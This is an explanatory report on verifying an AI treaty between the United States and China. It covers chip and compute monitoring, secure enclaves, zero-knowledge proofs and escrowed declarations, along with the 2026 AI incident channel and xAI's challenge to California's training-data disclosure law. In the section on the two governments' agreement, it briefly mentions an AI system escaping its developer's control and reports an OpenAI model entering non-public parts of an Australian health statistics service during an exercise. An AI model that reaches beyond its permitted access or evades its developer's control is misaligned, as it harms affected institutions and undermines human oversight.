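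MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of its verification research adds a cruder option. Large training runs need fast links between groups of chips, so a treaty could cap the speed of those links. MIRI concedes that better methods of training across distant machines would weaken this control.

Taps and coils can't monitor hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose following a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, to check that large numbers don't disappear. Chips could also report their own location. In MIRI's account, a chip would contact several servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip, and current chips aren't built to stop a well-funded attacker from doing so. States would therefore also rely on older methods, such as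 whistleblowers, interviews and spying. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as the measures closest to being ready.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave builds the protection into the chip, so the parties don't need a separate guarded room. Each party encrypts its data and releases it only to a specific program that all of them have read, running on specific hardware. While the program runs, the hardware prevents anyone, including the machine's owner, from accessing the data. It then digitally signs the result so each party can confirm which program produced it. The industry calls this confidential computing, and Nvidia's recent AI chips support it.

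OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Harack, they showed that several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them, without revealing that data to each other. Baker and colleagues describe the work as a pilot programme for confidential safety evaluations. Harack believes that AI companies and regulators could use the approach at scale today.

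The demonstration showed that the procedure works when all participants cooperate, but not whether the enclave would withstand an attack by one of them. Under a treaty between rivals, the machine's owner would have a strong incentive to attack it.

Enclaves would fix at least one weakness in current practice. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the tested model was the one the public was using. MIRI suggests that a verifier could require proof that the weights and code inside the enclave are identical to those in training or in service, which would expose a developer who submitted a weaker model for testing. A hash would be enough to compare the weights.

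With the same hardware and secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, each chip could also sign a record of everything it computed. Baker and colleagues say this would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, because other methods rely on inferring it from outside.

Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Makers of AI chips rarely invite outside experts to attack their designs, and security competes with speed. Most hardware flaws cannot be repaired after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and five leading developers alone were using more than that many chips by the end of 2025.

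Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models of low or medium sensitivity, but would not rely on it if the United States or China made a serious effort to break it. A treaty on the most advanced AI would involve both countries and cover the models they would most like to steal.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-running and enclaves both depend on hardware that someone has to protect. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, relies on mathematics for its secrecy.

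The usual illustration involves two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Each time, the owner of the balls says whether the friend swapped them. Someone guessing would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million tries. After twenty correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

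In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an AI developer keeps its model's weights secret but publishes a commitment that binds the developer to those weights. It then proves that the model with those weights reaches a stated score on a public set of text. The auditor learns that the claim is true but nothing more about the weights or the model's internal calculations. A developer that swapped in other weights, changed the declared design or overstated the score would have a negligible chance of producing an acceptable proof.

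*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides existing systems into three classes. Some prove that a given output came from a given model. Others prove that each step of a training run used the data and weights the developer had committed to, and can combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. The rest prove a single property, such as the score in *zkLLMPoT*.

Verifying a limit on training compute requires a step-by-step proof, because the number of steps determines the number of calculations. These proofs are also the most demanding, so researchers have started with small adjustments to existing models, where most of the weights stay fixed. A proof of a model's score can take much less computing because the work needn't grow with the length of training, but for the same reason it can't show how much computing the training took.

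*Sable* (2026), a proof system for large language models, produces proofs of 106 to 477 mebibytes for the three models tested, about the size of a short video. Checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core, which any treaty body could manage. But *Sable* covers only inference, and it isn't zero-knowledge. The verifier sees the prompts, the outputs and some of the model's internal values, so a company that used the system for a secret model would in effect publish that model. The present version is meant for models whose weights are already public, and the layers that would hide the weights are still to come. The figures therefore don't include the overhead of secrecy, which is the reason a treaty would want such proofs.

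*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published in June 2026, describes a system that relies on repeated computation for now and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become viable.

Better engineering can't remove every limit on zero-knowledge proofs. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for all checks that depend on something outside the computer, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test, however long the computers run. In one example, a company wants to show a partner that its secret drug molecule passes a laboratory test. The partner needs a sample to run the test independently, but the sample reveals the molecule's structure.

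This result would not apply to a treaty that only limited training compute, because counting calculations needs no outside opinion. It might apply to a rule that models must not help people make biological weapons, if scientists have to judge the model's answers. Chiesa and colleagues propose that the outside expert or laboratory digitally sign each answer they give, which makes a zero-knowledge proof possible again. The expert still sees the questions, though, and both sides have to trust the expert to sign only honest answers. A treaty body would then need a few people who know sensitive things about several companies, and it would have to bind them with secrecy agreements, as the OPCW does.

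### A declaration that opens in stages

Some data eventually has to come out, because inspectors can't visit a site without knowing its address. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way to release it gradually, with North Korea in mind. A government in that position is reluctant to hand over a complete list of its nuclear sites at the start of talks, partly because an enemy could use the list to choose targets. Under the scheme, the state commits to a complete declaration at the outset but hands it over sealed. It then opens one part at a time as the talks progress, and inspectors check each part.

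For data centres, the government could write one entry per site, with separate fields for the address, the owner, the tenants and the number of chips. It would hash each field with its own random value and give the other side the list of hashes. Each month the two sides could pick a few sites at random, and the government would reveal their addresses and chip counts so that inspectors could count the chips. The tenants' names could stay hidden unless the counts didn't match.

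The seal also helps to expose sites missing from the list. If satellite images show a large data centre that the government hasn't yet disclosed, the other side can ask it to open the entry for that address. A government that left the site off the list can't add it, because the other side already holds all the hashes. The length of the list would reveal the number of sites, so the government might want to pad it with dummy entries.

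Companies would benefit mainly from the delay. On Andersson Sundén and colleagues' estimate of how fast AI changes, a chip count that the other side sees two years late would be nearly out of date. Until an entry opens, the other government holds only a fingerprint, so a thief who broke into its computers couldn't read the data. Once the government has opened an entry, the escrow can't undo the disclosure. The data then needs the same legal protection as an ordinary declaration, so the escrow supplements the chemical weapons model rather than replacing it.

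### Whose chips, and what happens after a mismatch

All of these tools except the purely mathematical ones need equipment that both governments trust. The United States would suspect China of tampering with any chip from a Chinese supplier, either to spy or to fake the results, and China would have the same suspicion about American chips. For the monitoring devices, Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides use and examine, with each side free to scan the devices and take apart a random sample. That is plausible for a cable tap but much harder for a modern AI processor with tens of billions of transistors, which is why Cankaya and colleagues designed their approach to avoid processors that both sides have to trust.

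Much of the rest has not been built. When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, the open tasks included the trusted clusters, suitable sensors and taps, tamper-proof server enclosures, and reliable tests for forged training records. They thought states could probably get round all the hardware-based checks until researchers made substantial progress. The work on rounding and on electric current has since shortened that list a little. Harack thinks a complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The field is still small. A May 2026 workshop on the subject, held by the AI safety research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, drew just over a hundred researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

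Some critics doubt that better technology would be enough. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical methods for verifying AI rest on systematic fallacies, which create loopholes for dishonest developers and lead the public to trust a process that doesn't deserve it. This danger applies to a treaty too, because the guarded computer can confirm only that the files it received fit together, and a politician could easily present "matches" as proof that a country has no secret programme.

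The checks could also raise false alarms. Suppose the re-run wrongly reports a mismatch for one honest segment in 10,000. With 300 checks per run, about 3 per cent of honest runs would fail, and a country with fifty monitored runs a year would face a false accusation about every eight months. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another essay from June 2026, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. But the checks would deter cheating much less if a cheat could pass off every anomaly as a malfunction. The essay recommends testing the system in advance to learn which errors are common, and agreeing on a series of steps in which the developer discloses more and more until both sides know whether the cause was a fault or fraud. An honest developer could therefore still end up showing its training code to foreign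 inspectors after a false alarm.

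## The case against giving detailed data to a rival state

Sceptics of data exchange want to rule out from the start any outcome in which foreign inspectors read a company's training code. Like the companies, they worry about losing business to competitors, but they also worry about war, because data that shows whether a country is keeping its word can also reveal its weaknesses.

### Enough to verify, too much to be safe

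The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set out the general argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two states that arm against each other would both save money by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is monitoring. Each state needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is complying. But, as Daley summarises the point, the same access can reveal vulnerabilities that the other side could exploit in a later crisis or war.

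The argument is easier to follow if we treat transparency as a single quantity, t. Suppose that verifying the deal takes at least t_v, and that neither side can safely allow more than t_s. A deal is then possible only if

t_v ≤ t_s

If verifying compliance requires more access (t_v) than a state can safely grant (t_s), every level of access either leaves room to cheat or endangers the state that grants it, and the deal fails even if both governments want the limit. This is a simplification, because some data is good evidence of compliance and reveals little else. Designers of guarded computers and zero-knowledge proofs are looking for such data.

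One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors needed access to many sites to confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, and Iraq's government feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to attack the country. The United States and Britain did bomb Iraq in December 1998. A few months later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

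Governments sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out of a treaty whatever would need inspectors to verify. Daley describes the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

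For AI, t_v depends heavily on the limit. Under the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft, a thousand H100 chips could break the rules in twelve days. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimate were using the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a verifier would have to notice the misuse of one chip in 6,000. That would take data on every cluster of any size, and probably on what each one was doing. If the limit were a thousand times higher, breaking it would take a million H100s for twelve days, or a hundred thousand for four months, and the verifier could ignore nearly all the smaller sites. An agreement that covered only the very largest runs would therefore need much less company data.

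### Beer, vaccines and data centres

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine how the trade-off depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect a violation. If the technology is deeply integrated, that access exposes more information unrelated to the treaty. Arms control is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated.

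Missiles in silos are easy to recognise and stay where they are, but biotechnology is much harder to monitor. In discussing this work, Daley points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the plant around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets.

Daley places AI between the two. A large data centre is easy to find because it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a cooling system. But the same building may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the run. The monitor could then learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. This risk is growing for the United States, since the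 Pentagon rents much of its computing from the companies that a treaty would cover.

Beijing also has reason to refuse, because American officials could use the serial numbers in Scher and colleagues' chip register to work out which Nvidia chips had reached China despite US export controls, and then close the route they took. Washington tightened those controls again in November 2026, three days before the two presidents met, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Chinese officials would have to assume that any honest chip count would help the United States enforce the controls.

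### Daley's feedback loop

Coe and Vaynman treat the two limits as fixed. Daley thinks that with AI, trying to deal with either one can make the other worse. His test case is a US–China agreement that requires each side to declare in advance any training run above a set size and lets a joint body monitor the run.

A state that shares data with a rival fears that the rival will infer secrets the data was not meant to reveal. Even repeated bare confirmations that a lab has complied could show how often it runs experiments, and gaps in chip availability could show how reliable a country's computing is. The rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. The state therefore judges each disclosure by the worst that could come of it and hands over less, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand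 a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive access, which makes the state fear spying even more.

The people who make these demands may have a valid technical point. In the test ban debates, American opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and the risk of being caught was considerable. How much weight to give the possibility was a political choice. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, such as over how small a hidden run monitors must be able to detect and how quickly.

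Monitoring technology won't necessarily protect trade secrets, because software that detects forbidden training runs can also extract secrets from innocuous data. Treaty limits also go out of date. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computing, and some models now gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. To keep up, verifiers would ask for kinds of data that companies never agreed to provide.

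As a remedy, Daley proposes requiring that compliance data be separable from secrets, which he calls filterability. The inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore secrets. Before a treaty relied on a device, the technical body would state what the device could reveal beyond compliance, then test how much leaked when someone asked many questions or combined the answers with other data. Daley concedes that some leakage is unavoidable, and that no such rule can control what a country's spies infer from other sources.

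Daley supports some exchange, and wants the two countries' scientists to start testing monitoring tools together before their governments take fixed positions. There is some reason to think the loop can stop. Soviet leaders rejected on-site inspections as spying for decades, then accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy probably mattered more than any new instrument. That fits Daley's view that governments decide on political grounds how much doubt to accept, but it also means an AI treaty might have to wait for leaders who want one.

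### The treaty that biotechnology companies feared

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Between 1995 and 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. Those negotiations are the closest precedent for AI because the industry facing inspection was private, competitive and worried about its secrets.

Each year, governments would have declared their biodefence work, the laboratories that handled the most dangerous germs, and vaccine plants and some other sites that grew microbes. The forms mainly covered the type and scale of the work, so companies would not have had to declare their production methods. Inspectors would also have visited some declared sites, chosen at random.

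PhRMA, the main association of American drug makers, objected most strongly to these visits. It would accept investigations when there was evidence of a violation, but not routine inspections. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a valuable protein, and an inspector could carry away a few cells of it on a swab. Companies also feared that people would see an inspection as a sign of suspicion. American regulators already inspected their plants, but those regulators answered to American courts. Model weights are more like the strain than like a chemical sample, because thieves could copy the weights just as they could grow more of the strain.

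The negotiators tried to protect companies. The draft rules of early 2000, which *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reviews line by line, resembled those of the OPCW, including the need-to-know rule and each government's right to classify its own data. The draft was stricter in one respect, because former staff would have had to keep secrets indefinitely instead of for five years.

More than a year before the talks failed, the delegates had agreed on most of the secrecy rules. The main confidentiality article had only four sets of square brackets, which negotiators used to mark disputed wording. One open question was whether the organisation should remove confidential details from visit reports before sending them to every member. The members would have received each other's declarations in any case.

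In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. He said it would do little to catch or deter cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he was saying that the transparency needed for verification (t_v) exceeded the most the United States could safely accept (t_s). The talks stopped that summer. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention still has no standing inspection system.

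Business secrets were only one of the causes. Daley also lists disputes about biodefence and export controls. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, but the Western states refused. The United States also had military secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, both in the name of defence. The new Bush administration was also wary of arms treaties in general.

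European governments, some with large drug industries, supported the draft, so it is hard to argue that companies can never accept such a system. A fairer conclusion may be that strict confidentiality rules weren't enough to persuade a government that already doubted the treaty. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, and the secrets involved are worth more to a rival.

### What sceptics would accept instead

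Most people who hold this view still want some warning of danger, and national intelligence is one source. The US–Soviet arms agreements of 1972 relied on satellites and other remote methods, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. With this approach, companies don't have to report anything, and neither state has to trust the other's figures. Satellites can reveal a new data centre and its approximate size, but not what its chips are computing.

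Another option is to exchange detailed data only among allies. In late 2024 the British and American government testing institutes jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Such exchanges can improve testing methods and give governments practice in handling company secrets. But allies' companies also compete with each other, and an agreement between Britain and the United States provides no information about a training run in China.

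Incident alerts would require governments to share the least data. Each government would warn the other when something had gone seriously wrong, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, but would not have to report chips or training runs in normal times. The United States and China chose this option in 2026.

### What the two governments agreed

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to become more transparent.

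Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced plans for a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident". She also quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

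The Chinese side appears to want more detailed rules. Wallstreetcn's commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* draws on a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. It sets out an agenda for November that includes a common definition of serious risk. The two sides would also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government does not report.

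Bessent gave a shorter list in a speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later the governments still hadn't announced who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should follow one, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

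It is unclear whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a conversation between presidents, not a working session of officials. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails", which he did not define, according to BigGo Finance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month, and by early December neither government seems to have publicly confirmed that it had met. The officials may have met privately, or the two governments may be counting the Shenzhen conversation as the session.

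Neither government has published anything that commits it to handing over company data. The planned exchange on testing covers methods and the alert channel covers events, though an alert would still have to contain some facts about a company. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI model that got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry, a useful alert would give the systems affected, the time of the intrusion and the signs to look for, and it might also have to identify the developer. It would not need to include the weights, the training method or the number of chips, so a competitor would learn little from it beyond the embarrassing news.

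Brookings fellow Kyle Chan thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. These exchanges would go further than alerts, and sceptics could probably accept them if each government chose what to send.

### The cost of knowing little

The main reply to the sceptics is that secrecy has risks too. A government that can't see what its rival is doing will tend to plan for the worst, and its rival then has to respond to those plans.

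The best-known example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American officials and politicians feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the Soviet leadership encouraged the idea. By 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States had meanwhile sped up its own missile programme, and went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. Soviet secrecy thus helped to enlarge the American arsenal.

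Sceptics could point out that the correction of the mistake came mostly from spy satellites, without any Soviet declarations. But satellites could photograph missile sites, whereas a data centre secretly training a model looks much like one answering customers' questions. An American agency that relied only on pictures of Chinese data centres might have to assume that all of them were training the most dangerous model they could, and a Chinese agency would have to assume the same about New Carlisle.

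Alerts help only after something has happened, and governments can misread them without shared background knowledge. Christopher LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, warns that the two countries have no common criteria for when an incident deserves notice or how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government that knew roughly what systems the other was running could more easily believe its explanation.

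Daley argues for limited monitoring because advance warning of each other's largest runs would let both sides go on developing AI with less fear of a sudden leap. But a state that learns of a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model can no longer prevent it. This is a problem for any plan that protects companies by delaying disclosure, since a chip count too old to help a competitor may also be too old to serve as a warning.

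Daley's argument also depends on what each side expects from winning. Both countries gain from fewer surprises if a lead in AI is likely to be short, but if a large enough lead could become permanent, the country in front has little reason to give away part of its advantage. Sedensky reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the grounds that this would help China catch up. An American government that thinks this way could refuse to declare its companies' training runs even if monitoring technology were perfect.

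## The case for making more of the data public

A government that doesn't want to give a rival any private advantage can refuse to share its companies' data or publish it for everyone. Critics of corporate secrecy prefer publication in most cases. They think companies call far too much of their information secret, which implies that a treaty should keep only a small confidential tier. Few of these critics have written about treaties, though. They have argued mostly about domestic law, especially a California rule that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, is trying to overturn that rule in court.

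### Why secrecy has critics

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting California in July 2026. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what outsiders can learn about AI systems, and that transparency laws can break up these "information monopolies". *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, gives a reason closer to what a treaty would address. It argues that leaving certain material out of the training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people build biological or chemical weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether developers have left this material out unless the developers disclose something about their data.

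Secrecy also favours large firms. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, supports California's law partly because it could help identify market concentration in AI. A confidential treaty exchange could add to large firms' advantage, because officials who had read the files could later take jobs at the developers that pay best, while start-ups would have no access to the files. A start-up whose training run was refused by the national authority couldn't check whether a bigger company had been treated more leniently.

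The critics also say that competitors already know much of what companies guard. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its GPT-3 model listed the five collections of text it had used, the size of each and its share of the training mix. Three years later OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the training data, the hardware and the training compute, and cited competition and safety. Other developers still publish such figures. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so anyone can estimate the training compute:

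6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is more than three times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban a training run. DeepSeek had its own reason to publish, since it could use the figures to advertise how cheaply it trained a model. Still, it voluntarily published a number that a treaty might class as Protected.

Employees also carry knowledge between companies, and California law voids most agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. xAI sued OpenAI over former xAI staff who had moved there. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the case for good because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Staff moves may spread a lot of knowledge, which would weaken the case for secrecy. But a company that loses a secret this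 way can have great trouble proving it, which gives it a reason to guard the secret more closely.

Competitors can also use a model to learn what it does well, and can even train their own models on its answers, but they learn much less about its training data this way. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and that even a determined attacker can't extract everything. So the claim that rivals already know this information is fairly strong for chips and compute but weaker for data.

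### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones.

The summary must address twelve topics. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and give the type and number of data points, though the number can be a range. They must say whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes personal information, information about groups of consumers, or material under copyright, trademark or patent. They must also describe any cleaning and say when they collected the data, when they first used it, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated)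 data.

AB 2013 doesn't require developers to publish their weights, source code or datasets. It exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets. It provides only for public disclosure, with no confidential tier, so it is a harsher test of the case for openness than most treaties would be.

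### What xAI said it would lose

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary of its own, which it said gave away no secrets. It feared that the state would demand more.

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) identifies three secrets: where its data comes from, how much it uses, and how it cleans and refines the data. It gives legal text as an example. Most developers would think of taking court decisions from the courts' own websites, but one of them might also use a less obvious source and end up with a better legal model. If that developer had to name the source, its competitors would go and get the same material. The size of a dataset would help them find gaps in their own collections, and the cleaning method would show them which data the developer valued most.

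xAI described its confidentiality agreements, security tests, and rules that limit each employee to the datasets a project needs, to show that it treated these facts as secrets. It argued that California was taking its property without paying for it, because the Supreme Court has accepted since 1984 that trade secrets can be property. It also objected that AB 2013 gave it no way to mark an item as confidential. Its other two claims were that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and that the law was too vague to follow.

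### Why the judge refused

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law for xAI while the case went on. He accepted that datasets and details about them could, hypothetically, be trade secrets. But he found that xAI had relied on "generalized, abstract pleading" and so had not shown that it would probably win (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic 2026, in *Trade Secrets 2026*).

According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. It argued that the differences were what mattered, but it never said that its datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were unusual. Courts in that part of the country expect a company to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from what everyone in the field knows.

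The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely than other speech, though California still has to show that its rule directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but an injunction requires a likelihood. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Bernal thought it implausible that the summaries would be useless to every consumer, but left open the possibility that further evidence might show they were of limited use. He also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

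xAI's competitors had already weakened its position. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, pointed out in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries instead of suing. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI will probably have to show why a similar summary would cost it more than it cost them.

xAI appealed in March, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings until it does, and developers must go on publishing in the meantime. The appeal concerns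 only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a victory for xAI would not settle whether its data are trade secrets.

The judges' reasoning may matter more than which side wins the case. xAI wants them to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding free speech test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling on those grounds could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including the AI safety laws that several states have passed. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit that organised one of the briefs supporting California, expects the state to win.

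### Ingredients and recipes

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summaries to the ingredient label on a packet of food, which tells shoppers what is in the product but not the quantities or the method. xAI's best reply is that in AI the list of ingredients is a large part of the recipe. It cites an earlier ruling that a novel combination of public facts can itself be a trade secret, and in its appeal it argues that even a partial list of sources could tip off competitors.

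Companies worry that publishing a list of their training data would help competitors find a good mix of sources. Suppose a competitor knows of twenty collections of text that might improve a model. It could combine them in 2^20 ways, or about a million, but can afford only a few large training runs. A published list of the twelve that a successful developer used would identify one combination, and a size range for each would give the rough proportions. In practice, the competitor could test each collection on small models or simply train on all twenty, so the list would save it less work than the calculation suggests. The developer would still lose an advantage if one of the twelve was an obscure archive that nobody else had thought of licensing.

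Publication is also permanent, whereas officials can later publish a fact they wrongly kept secret. That is a good reason to withhold doubtful items for a while, but a weak reason to withhold them forever. AI changes so quickly that the size of a training run will probably be of little use to competitors after two or three years. The name of a source that the developer still relies on would stay useful for longer.

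Treaty negotiators, unlike California, would also have to worry about which parties gain most from publication. Everyone would publish under the same rule, but the followers would benefit more than the leader, because they would learn more from its data than it would from theirs. Publication also wouldn't satisfy people who worry about war, since anyone planning an attack could use a public list of data centres and their chips.

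### Do the summaries tell anyone much?

Shen and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, favour transparency but doubt that laws like California's make companies disclose enough to achieve the laws' aims. A person who wants to know whether a developer trained on their private data needs a way to ask about a particular document, which a summary doesn't provide. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who suspects that xAI trained its Grok models on one of their drawings. The summary may suggest a source and a period to check, but AB 2013 does not require a searchable list of works.

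Enforcement is another weakness, because an outsider who has only the finished model can hardly check a statement about its training data. Disclosures can look incomplete even in court. In a copyright case, Meta said it had used nine magazine issues from a span of seventeen years, and in September 2026 the judge called that "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Finally, Shen and colleagues worry that even accurate summaries may change nothing, because few people read them and developers can carry on as before.

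The published summaries partly support this. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together, lists broad groups such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. xAI's is about as general. This weakens the critics' best evidence, which is that the summaries seem to have done OpenAI and Anthropic no harm. Summaries this vague could hardly have harmed anyone, so they don't show that detailed publication would be safe.

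Supporters of the law answer that ordinary consumers aren't the only readers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology mentions financial advisers, who have duties to their clients, and managers who buy AI for regulated industries. Foreign experts would read a treaty declaration more closely than any of them, so vague statements would be more useful to both verifiers and spies.

Membership access, one of Shen and colleagues' categories, might suit a treaty better than published summaries. Someone submits a document and is told whether the training data included it. That would suit a ban on a particular set of dangerous biological data. A guarded computer could give the answers, with the same limit on questions as for its other checks.

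### Making companies name the harm

The ruling against xAI suggests a rule for deciding what belongs in a treaty's secret tier. Under the chemical weapons model, a government can mark a file as confidential indefinitely. The critics' view points to the opposite default, in which a declared item would become public on a fixed date unless the company named the item, explained how a competitor could use it, and showed that competitors couldn't already find it out.

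OpenAI could not claim that the total power of its computing fleet is secret, because it has already disclosed that figure. A general statement that "infrastructure data is commercially sensitive" would fail for the same reason that xAI's complaint did. Anthropic would have a much better case for hiding how many chips it rents at Colossus 1, since it could point out that OpenAI would learn how much capacity Anthropic had for its next model. Even that claim could expire after about two years.

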